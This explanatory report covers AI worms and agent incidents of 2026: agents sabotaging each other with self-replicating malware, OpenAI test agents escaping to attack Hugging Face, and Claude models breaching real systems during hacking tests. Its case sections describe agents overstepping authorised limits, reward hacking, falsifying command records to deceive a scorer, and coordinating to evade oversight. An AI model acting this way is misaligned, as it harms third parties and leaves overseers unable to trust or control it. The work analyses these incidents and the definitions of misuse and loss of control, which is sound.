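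Watkins also thinks that human attackers are a more immediate worry than AI systems roaming the internet on their own. That is a good reason to doubt stories about models that escape by themselves, but model-driven worms are still a concern because a human attacker is the most likely to release one. Air and colleagues also treat the two dangers separately, noting that a rogue model would face extra barriers, such as obtaining its own weights. David Lie, a Toronto professor who commented on Guan and colleagues' manuscript but was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that the work was a "wake-up call". Preparing for such a worm makes sense whichever danger comes first, because the same patches and network divisions would slow it down.

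### Who decided what

In each of these experiments, people decided to attack, chose the goal, wrote the tools and started the worm. In the Toronto runs, the model decided how to attack each machine, while in Palisade's tests the prompt also named the target. The worms ran unattended and chose their own methods, so they were independent in two of the four senses. There is no sign that they pursued a goal of their own. Even the worm that edited its own code did so after a setback in its assigned task.

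That makes releasing a model-driven worm a clear case of misuse if the person who releases it means harm. But that person's decisions are less directly connected to the damage than in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, where operators chose the victims and approved the main steps. Someone who releases a model-driven worm may approve nothing afterwards and never learn which organisations it reached, although they still decided to let the model pick the victims.

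Suppose the dismissed employee releases such a worm with instructions to erase the company's files and spare everyone else's. An ordinary worm could not tell a hospital's computer from the company's unless its author had supplied a list. A worm that uses a language model might identify the hospital from the name on a login page and leave its files alone. In that respect, its behaviour could match its author's intent more closely than that of any earlier worm.

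A worm ordered to leave certain machines alone would have to obey every time. If it queries its language model 300 times on each of 20 machines, and one answer in 10,000 disregards the order, the chance of at least one lapse is about 45 percent. The success rates in these studies measure how many machines a worm can take over, so they don't show whether it would leave one alone. Researchers could test this by ordering the worm to avoid one machine on the test network and making that machine the easiest to break into.

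An angry employee might not bother to give such an order. If the employee tells the model to erase everything within reach and the worm spreads to the hospital, the model has done as it was told, because the instruction covered the hospital even though the employee never meant to harm it.

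## Attacks and malware that no user requested

An employee who tells a worm to erase everything within reach has asked for an attack. But in 2026, several AI companies disclosed attacks that nobody had asked for, against targets that nobody had chosen. In one experiment, models wrote malware during routine programming work. These cases seem to contradict the second premise of the tool view, that the harmful aim comes from the person who makes the request.

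A defender of the tool view can say that the tool hit the wrong target when people told a model to hack one thing and it hacked another, but not when the task had nothing to do with hacking.

### Three agents rewriting one program

The clearest example of unrequested malware comes from a laboratory experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model access to a server running a Python program. They told each copy to move the program to a different programming language, and did not tell it about the other two copies. They ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model they tested.

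The three instructions were incompatible, so each agent soon found something undoing its work. Every model tested assumed the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and shut down the others' programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. One copy of Claude Opus 4.8 planned to make its sabotage script look like a system health monitor. Anthropic calls the results "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware".

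The official definitions of malware that require a person to intend harm fit these scripts poorly, because the researchers asked only for a translation. To cover the scripts, the definitions would have to include software whose harmful purpose first appears in a model's output.

The models differed mainly in how the conflict ended. Anthropic counted an episode as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. With Claude Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 episodes (98 percent) ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models were settled within two hours.

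Mythos 5's truce rate of 98 percent measures how the fighting stopped, not how often the model behaved well. Some Mythos 5 agents locked out their rivals, then reversed the lockout and negotiated. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can take forceful action faster.

In many of the successful truces, the agents removed their malicious code, left written apologies and asked for a person to intervene. Some Mythos 5 agents instead settled the matter themselves with a contest over which language made the program perform best. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents then abandoned their instructions. Only one of the three instructions could be carried out, but the people who gave them should have decided which.

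The experimenters partly caused this conflict by giving the agents incompatible instructions for the same work, which made trouble predictable. But most people in that position would check with whoever assigned the work before sabotaging each other, and the agents turned to sabotage first. The situation was also not wholly invented, since Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the experiment.

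The conflict may have escalated so reliably partly because copies of a model tend to make the same choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents building a game each independently named their work "mvp-game-loop". If one copy mistakes an obstacle for an attack, the other two probably will too.

Similar choices can also do damage without hostility. When Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity, each agent tried to get its own jobs through by checking the queue up to 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. The Morris worm overloaded machines in much the same way.

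### Other attacks during ordinary work

The experiment harmed nobody outside Anthropic, but there are other cases like it. In March 2026 the security company Irregular reported on agents that launched attacks during ordinary tasks. According to The New York Times, the OpenAI agent that tried to break into a government website had been doing simple data retrieval.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds a case from training. An agent assigned to recreate a software package exploited an unknown flaw in the interface that tested its work, copied the original package into its submission and received a high reward. In its written reasoning, it had wondered whether this was allowed and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine."

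Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a task's reward in a way that the people who set the task did not intend. Most reward hacking, such as looking up an answer on a public website, is harmless to outsiders. The software package case is more serious because the shortcut was a break-in, even though it targeted OpenAI's own testing system. The person who set the task wanted working software and had no use for an attack.

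These cases show that an agent can attack without being asked to. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because researchers designed some of the situations to provoke attacks and found other cases by searching for misconduct.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The best-documented attack that nobody requested began in July 2026 with a test of hacking ability. OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the "flag". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher, reports that the instructions made clear that agents should use only that flaw. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that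 OpenAI did not publish the prompt itself.

The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, which would leave those tasks with no honest solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another came from this group.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other, but some of them got out of the test and began communicating through an improvised message board. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started, about 1,200 used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol,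 which OpenAI has released to the public.

Hugging Face's investigators recovered a record of about 17,600 actions that the agents took between July 9 and July 13, or nearly three a minute. According to their timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents opened no customer content except five datasets that seemed to be connected with hacking tests. They also took passwords and other credentials and gained wide control over internal systems. Before that, they had broken into a program run by a customer of another company, Modal. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public, but it had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

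To the victim, the intrusion looked like a deliberate crime. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, that an autonomous agent system had driven the intrusion. It did not know whether "the attacker" had defeated the safeguards of a commercial model or used an open-weight model that had none. On July 20, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test, and it announced this the next day. An intrusion nobody wanted can leave the same traces as deliberate misuse, so a victim may be unable to tell the two apart without knowing what the agents' operator had asked for.

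METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. Hugging Face itself inferred that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without hacking its target. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. METR had AI agents classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several reasons, and METR found an interest in the scorer in 97 and an interest in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89.

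OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

A person had still given the agents the aim of passing the test, which suggests that they chose only the means, but some of their actions fit that description less well. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks to collect passwords or information for the group. Others agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail. One agent concluded "Sacrifice rational" after considering whether ending its run early, with much of its budget left, would forfeit its own chance.

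Nobody had asked any agent to sacrifice its own task to help strangers cheat. This is the closest any of these cases comes to a goal that the system chose for itself, but OpenAI trains some models to work in teams, and its investigators believe that the unauthorised communication grew out of that training. If so, the agents were misapplying teamwork that their developer had taught them. Many of the agents that volunteered also believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

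### What the agents wrote while attacking

Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in.

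In another exchange, an agent paused because the user had not asked it to attack Hugging Face. A second agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, which the first took as authorisation. Under the tool argument, an agent's authority comes from a person, but here the first agent accepted authorisation from another agent, and neither had any authority over Hugging Face.

A few agents refused. One called what it saw on the board clearly unethical and took no part. Another vetoed a proposal to send the owner of a dataset an email disguised as an ordinary request, because that would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access. The group obeyed the veto but kept hacking. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person.

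Newport warns that a model's written reasoning may not explain what it does, and that warning applies to all of these remarks. The refusals are better evidence because they were also actions. Agents in similar conditions behaved differently, so the conditions alone did not determine what each one did.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. In at least 96 of the transcripts, agents tested this on a small scale, with the record showing one command while they ran another. In the cases METR examined, the agents said they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer. They rarely seemed interested in deceiving people, but a false record would also mislead an investigator.

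METR's findings deserve more weight than a company's account of itself, but they have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, covered only the period up to July 13, and let the company remove non-public information from the published text. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule out that it had, and warns that the model's summaries may have been too favourable to the agents.

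OpenAI concluded that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The contributing faults it identified in the models were reward hacking, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and the adoption of other agents' goals. It also admitted failures of its own.

### Break-ins from a supposed simulation

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and it found that Claude models had also entered real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30 and a fourth in September. The four incidents involved seven runs. In each run, a model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional organisation's computer. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

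| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, took credentials and user data, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malware in a public software registry, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Explained the signs away and continued |
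| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company's application | Treated the targets as simulated for most of the run, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

Of these cases, the Mythos 5 incident most resembles the dismissed employee's worm, except that the model released the malware. People had asked for an attack on a fictional company, and the model placed working malware where anyone could install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it in about an hour, before the registry removed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. The harm was small partly because these companies reached the package before other users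 did.

The July report, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), calls the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that surrounds a model.) On this account, Claude was like the deceived locksmith. It attacked real systems because its developer had told it that none were within reach.

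By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and for recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made strong claims in July about what Claude believed based only on Claude's own statements.

Several experiments with the Mythos 5 transcript led to the new verdict. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. To test whether it could have recognized that it was real, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its commands one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model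 clearly wrote that the system was real at only about 1 percent of its steps.

The researchers then went back to the point before the model committed to publishing the malware and edited the transcript to add signs that the target was real. The share of continuations in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at around 45 percent. When a line of text stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never published the malware by the original route, though in 22 percent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so.

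In these results, the model behaves something like a hunter who fires at a shape in the bushes after hearing that it may be a person, and lowers the gun only when told that it is. "Reckless" is a fair word for that, and using it requires no theory of what goes on inside the model. The experiments have weaknesses, since the edited transcripts could not fully reproduce the original situation and other models graded many of the results. But they test what the model does when the evidence changes, which is sounder than relying on the model's explanation.

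They also show how quickly an instruction can lose its effect. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90 percent of the time if it came immediately before the next step, but only 40 percent if three of the model's own turns came in between. Runs in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a great deal of the model's own activity would have followed an instruction given at the start and could have weakened it.

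Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents, no coordination between agents, and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. In the Hugging Face intrusion, by contrast, agents coordinated and worked on falsifying their records. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents independently.

The misconfiguration cannot explain every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which it was deliberately given internet access. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report that Meta and Google confirmed break-ins by their own models.

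### The case for operators' error

The harm would not have occurred without mistakes by the people running these tests. They set tasks that called for hacking and left off safeguards used in the public versions of the same models, because they wanted to measure what the models could do. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, each failed to check that the test machines were offline. Anthropic's prompts also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the machines had been isolated as intended.

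OpenAI had more warning, as one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced a June 27 alert from a monitoring tool to agents using such a board to move through the network, but that those on call decided not to stop the test. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and approved a restart on July 7, and by the next day agents were using a new message board. OpenAI had tools that monitor a model's written reasoning but did not run them on this test. It estimates that the current version of those tools would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

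OpenAI tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. The model was the same, so the difference came from how people had set it up.

Schneier on Security compares the intrusion to the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab". The comparison is useful for thinking about carelessness, however the courts treat it, but it is less exact as an account of causes. Morris wrote the rule that made his worm overload machines, and anyone with the code could have found it. Nobody at OpenAI wrote a rule that led to the intrusion at Hugging Face, so an engineer who read every line of the testing software would not have found one.

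### The case for the model's choice

A similar comparison counts against blaming the operators alone. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and ran other models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. If the operators' mistakes were the whole explanation, changing the model in the same set-up should have made little difference.

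Thirty percent is still high. Anthropic is unsure how concerning it is, because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated. The internal research model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it first appeared, because the model usually kept attacking when researchers replayed that run from earlier points.

Such incidents were rare mostly because the situation that leads to them seldom arose. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and six of them, or about 0.004 percent, led to a break-in. Most of the runs did not combine an open connection with a task the model could not finish inside the test. The 80 percent figure is an estimate of how often Mythos 5 does harm when both conditions are present.

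The model's choice was also connected to its training. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing the limits of the tools provided, increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced them. A developer who accidentally rewards a habit is partly responsible for it. But this is a different failing from leaving a connection open, and securing the test machines better would not correct it.

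The two readings are therefore compatible, but how much each explains varies by case. The operators' mistakes explain the most in the Opus 4.7 incident, where the prompt set no limits and the real company had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model became much less likely to proceed. The operators' mistakes explain less of Mythos 5's behaviour, because added evidence barely changed what it did. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the instructions restricted the agents to one method of attack, and many of them wrote that they were exceeding their task.

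All of these incidents began with a request to hack something, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its own incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack. Its experiment with the three agents, published a month earlier, gives some reason to doubt this, because the agents attacked each other even though they had been given an ordinary programming job. The damage stayed on machines that Anthropic had set up for the experiment, and the safeguards on its products might stop something similar elsewhere.

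Suppose the employee in the invented case still has the job and holds no grudge. The employee asks an agent to move the company's records to a new system, not knowing that another department's agent has instructions to keep them where they are. Each agent finds the other undoing its work. One of them writes a program that copies itself from machine to machine and shuts down the other agent, and the program crosses the link and shuts down software that the hospital needs. The two departments should have talked to each other, and somebody gave the agents more access than they needed. If two clerks had been doing the agents' work, the same mistakes would probably have delayed the company by an afternoon.

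## Where misuse ends and loss of control begins

Nobody in the two departments meant any harm, so few people would call the hospital's trouble misuse. Whether it counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Some definitions cover any AI system that operates outside the scope its operators intended, while others require a system that nobody can stop. Part of the confusion comes from treating the two terms as mutually exclusive, when "misuse" describes how harm began and "loss of control" describes a situation that may follow.

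### Definitions that sort harm by its cause

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent AI from severely harming humanity. They distinguish four areas of risk:

- Misuse: a user deliberately tells the AI system to do something harmful that its developer did not want it to do.
- Misalignment: the AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer".
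- Mistakes: the system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that they would have harmful consequences the developer did not intend.
- Structural risks: harm arises from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

The first three definitions depend on the developer's intent. If a government trained its own model to attack hospitals, the attack would therefore be neither misuse nor misalignment, because the model would be doing what both its user and its developer intended. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive".

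They use "knowingly" broadly, to include a bias that a model has learned as a kind of instinct and cases where training has taught the model to believe sincerely that a harmful action is good. Even so, the word can be hard to apply. For instance, when Anthropic changed its mind about Mythos 5's break-in, the case moved from something like a mistake towards misalignment. "Mistake" had never fit well, because its definition covers only a short sequence of outputs and the model had been working for hours.

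The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into three groups: malicious use, which includes cyberattacks; malfunctions, which include loss of control and ordinary unreliability; and systemic risks, such as job losses. Its summary defines loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) quotes a fuller version of this definition, in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The fuller version therefore includes cases where people do regain control.

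The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI means general-purpose AI) sets a lower threshold for loss of control, which it defines as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these abilities is enough, so a model that nobody can reliably direct meets the definition even if it can still be shut down. The Code lists cyber offence separately, as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by making them easier for malicious people. According to the European Commission, these rules apply only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models.

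*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) classifies 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists by whether a human or an AI system causes them and whether the cause is intentional. It attributes 42 percent to AI systems and 38 percent to people, and classifies 35 percent as intentional and 35 percent as unintentional. These figures count entries in lists, so they reflect what experts have worried about, not how often each harm occurs.

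In their scheme, a harm is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. This includes side effects that an attacker foresaw but did not want, which Halstead and Righetti would count separately from the effects the attacker wanted. The same test applies to AI systems, so if an agent breaks into a server because it expects this to help with its task, the break-in is intentional even though no person asked for it.

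Slattery and colleagues put malware under misuse, and AI systems that pursue their own goals under a separate heading. They concede that choosing between a human and an AI cause is a simplification, because many harms come from the two interacting. They classified about a fifth of the risks as "Other", either for that reason or because the original description was ambiguous.

### Causes further back

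Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to the older division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. They argued that both labels draw attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in unintended ways. One of their examples is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

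More capable engineers might have made the same choice under the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what triggered the slide. An investigator who applied this to the Hugging Face intrusion would ask why OpenAI's agents left their test, and also why the company approved a restart so soon after the agents had caused an outage.

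Dafoe is also a co-author of the DeepMind paper, which made structural risks its fourth area but set a strict test for them. The conflict between the two departments' agents fails that test, although it looks structural, because either a phone call between the departments or tighter permissions for the agent that wrote the program would have prevented the damage.

Calling harm "structural" can also excuse people too easily. In a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. To Shah, "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was at fault. Another commenter placed negligence, meaning unintended harm caused by carelessness, between accident and misuse. Leaving a test machine connected to the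 internet by mistake seems to be negligence in this sense.

### Control as the ability to achieve one's goals

None of these definitions explains what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, or a fair lottery, because nobody can win it reliably. Control also belongs to somebody in particular and exists at a particular level. A delivery company may control whether parcels arrive on time without controlling how each driver steers.

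Chin and colleagues give four conditions for being in control:

- A person or organisation must be able to set goals and to change them later.
- There must be a working control loop, which senses what is happening, decides what to do and acts.
- The means of control must have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, as a heating system must be powerful enough for a blizzard. Engineers call this "requisite variety".
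- The goals of the people and parts that do the work must fit the overall goal well enough.

Suppose the dismissed employee wants the worm to erase the company's files (goal g) and leave everyone else's alone (goal h). Chin and colleagues write f(g, s) = yes if g is a plausible goal and s is a system that can reliably achieve it. If s is the worm, f(g, s) may be yes, but f(h, s) is no. The employee could have kept control of both goals by erasing the files on each of the company's machines in person, but gave up control of the second by choosing a worm.

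Once the worm is out, the employee meets none of the four conditions with respect to the hospital. The employee wants to spare the hospital but can no longer plausibly do so, can't see where the copies are, can't stop them, and wrote no limit into the request that would keep the worm from harming it.

The employer began to lose control before the worm erased any files. A company depends on staff whose goals roughly match its own. The dismissal ended that match, but the employee could still use a machine on the network. If nobody noticed the worm in time to disconnect the other machines, the company's control loop then failed too. Whether the company also lost control of its business depends mostly on its capacity to recover, since a company with good backups can restore its files and carry on.

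For the hospital, the worm is a disturbance from outside. If the staff can switch to paper records, the hospital has lost control of its files but not of treating its patients. If they can no longer find out which drugs a patient is taking, it has lost control of treatment too.

This view suits victims, because the hospital's loss is the same whether a model or a programmer wrote the worm. As Chin and colleagues emphasise, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. But their definition doesn't determine whether the harm was misuse, and it is so broad that a flood in the hospital's server room could also count as loss of control. They accept that loss of control in their sense has long existed.

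They also describe a trade-off that applies to agents: giving a subordinate more freedom and power usually helps it overcome obstacles, but leaves more room for it to work against the larger goal. An agent with an administrator's password can get past more obstacles, including those someone put there on purpose.

### Control of the worm and control of the model

The phrase "loss of control" doesn't specify what people have lost control of. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from safety engineering that requires an analyst to specify this. The analyst draws a diagram of a controller, the process it controls, the commands it sends and the feedback it receives, then writes down the limits the system must stay within. If the system leaves those limits, somebody has lost control of it. An AI system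 can be the controller or the controlled process. An agent is both, because people control the agent while the agent controls its tools.

The employee's worm needs two such diagrams. In one, the employee and the defenders try to control the worm, and in the other, the user and the company running the model try to control the model. If the model writes an ordinary worm in a chat window, people may lose control of the worm while the model remains easy to stop. The company can close the employee's account or withdraw the model, but neither step will affect any copy of the worm.

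The company had trained the model to refuse such requests, so a model that writes a worm is not reliably under the company's direction, though the employee is directing it successfully. Whether anyone has lost control of the model therefore depends on whose control is meant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* avoids this problem by requiring that the system be outside anyone's control.

The two diagrams begin to merge if the worm relies on a model while it runs. If the worm queries a company's model, the company can cut off access, which leaves the worm's copies in place but unable to plan. If the worm carries an open-weight model with it, defenders have to stop the worm and the model together. "The model" can mean the published weights or one running copy of them. People may lose control of the copies that worms carry while other people's copies of the same weights remain under control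 and do harmless work.

Barrett and colleagues note that a system can become dangerous even when every part behaves as intended. This fairly describes the two departments, whose agents were both trying to carry out their instructions. But the researchers have so far applied the method only to a simple arrangement, and they leave systems with several agents to future work.

### Degrees of loss of control

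Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety lab Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. They read the EU's Code as allowing for recovery, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* and several other sources require that there be no clear way to regain control. They also quote a broader definition from a US bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which includes an AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Read literally, this covers both Mythos 5's break-in and a shop's chatbot that gives a customer legal advice.

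Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control instead of a single threshold. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on a graph by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but falls below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

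On this scale, the break-ins of 2026 look like deviations. A model-driven worm that did as much damage as NotPetya would probably count as bounded loss of control. The scale makes it possible to take small incidents seriously without exaggerating them, which was one of its purposes. But it has no obvious place for harm that is mild and permanent. A slow worm on television boxes, like the kind Zhou and Freeman warned about, might do little damage but never go away. The graph also uses economic impact as a proxy, which could understate harm to hospital patients.

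### Six cases

The table applies four of the definitions to cases like those in the earlier sections. When a worm causes damage beyond its target, the entry on intent refers to that damage.

| Case | Area of risk (Shah and colleagues) | Cause and intent (Slattery and colleagues) | What is out of control | Loss of control under the EU Code of Practice? | Loss of control under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*? |
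|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written malware stays on target | Misuse | Human, intentional | Nothing | No | No |
| AI-written worm overshoots | Misuse | Human, unintentional | The worm | No | No |
| Model-driven worm overshoots | Misuse, perhaps with misalignment or a mistake | Human and AI, unintentional | The worm and any model it carries | Yes, if nobody can shut down its model | Only if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible |
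| Agent on a harmless task attacks | Usually misalignment | AI, intentional | The agent, until somebody stops it | Arguably | No |
| Agent in a hacking test reaches real systems | Misalignment or a mistake | Human and AI, often unintentional | The agent, until somebody stops it | Arguably | No |
| Person deliberately releases a system nobody can recall | Misuse | Human, intentional | The system | Yes | Yes |

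Under the EU's Code, an ordinary worm that spreads further than intended is not a case of loss of control, however much damage it does, because the Code is about control of a model and the worm runs without one. For a model-driven worm, the type of risk depends on the instructions. If the employee told it to erase everything within reach, the damage to the hospital is misuse alone. If the employee told it to spare the hospital, and the model recognised the hospital and attacked anyway, there was misalignment as well as misuse. If the model attacked because it mistook the hospital's machines for the company's, the damage came from an error.

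The two "arguably" entries reflect the Code's wording. The people running those agents could shut them down but had not managed to direct them reliably. But one failure to direct a system doesn't prove that people have lost the ability to direct it. In the hacking tests, the area of risk depends on what the agent knew. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that they were exceeding their task, which points to misalignment and makes their actions intentional in Slattery and colleagues' sense. Opus 4.7's attack on a real company that had the fictional target's name was closer to a mistake.

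Both of these cases fall between "misuse" and "loss of control." They aren't misuse, because no person wanted the harm, and they aren't loss of control in the stricter sense, because people could still stop the agents. The same is true of most of the unrequested attacks disclosed in 2026.

### A system that nobody can recall

The last case in the table is both misuse and loss of control, just as a forest fire can be both arson and out of control. Suppose the employee releases a worm that carries its own model, has no off switch and spreads so widely that nobody can remove it, exactly as the employee wanted. The release is misuse because the employee meant to do harm with a model whose developer did not want that, and the result is loss of control because nobody can stop the worm.

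Chin and colleagues point out that control is relative to a person. The worm is doing what the employee released it to do, so the employee has achieved a goal, while everyone else has lost control of their machines. If the employee regrets the release an hour later, the employee is in the same position as everyone else.

This case fits the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But the report classifies loss of control as a kind of malfunction, and a system that does what its releaser wanted is not malfunctioning. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), said that AI systems might undermine human control because of technical problems or because they were "intentionally designed to do so". Barrett and colleagues likewise found that the literature includes intentional loss of control, sometimes with human help.

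The best argument for keeping the labels separate is that different causes need different remedies. Shah and colleagues recommend countering misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from malicious people, which involves protecting a model's weights from theft, training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and restricting access to vetted users. For misalignment, they recommend better oversight during training and, in case that fails, limiting the model's access as if it were an untrusted insider. Vetting customers would not have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face, because OpenAI itself started the agents, and making a model always obey its user would not have stopped the employee.

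Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI, which are meant to prevent loss of control, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They are writing about future systems with general intelligence, but today's models raise a similar concern, since a model that follows instructions more faithfully is also more useful to someone with bad intentions. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. Developers and regulators could easily overlook the trade-off if they put misuse and loss of control under one name.

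The cause also affects how to respond in an emergency. Accidental loss of control tends to end once the connections between systems are cut, so Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for it, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. Gruetzemacher proposes a planned series of escalating steps against an AI system that intends to undermine human control, because such a system can adapt to circuit breakers. The employee's worm falls between the two cases, because the hostile intent is a person's but the worm can adapt. It would be safer to treat it as an adversary. Gruetzemacher also warns that dormant copies may survive containment, and reconnecting the machines too early would then restart the outbreak.

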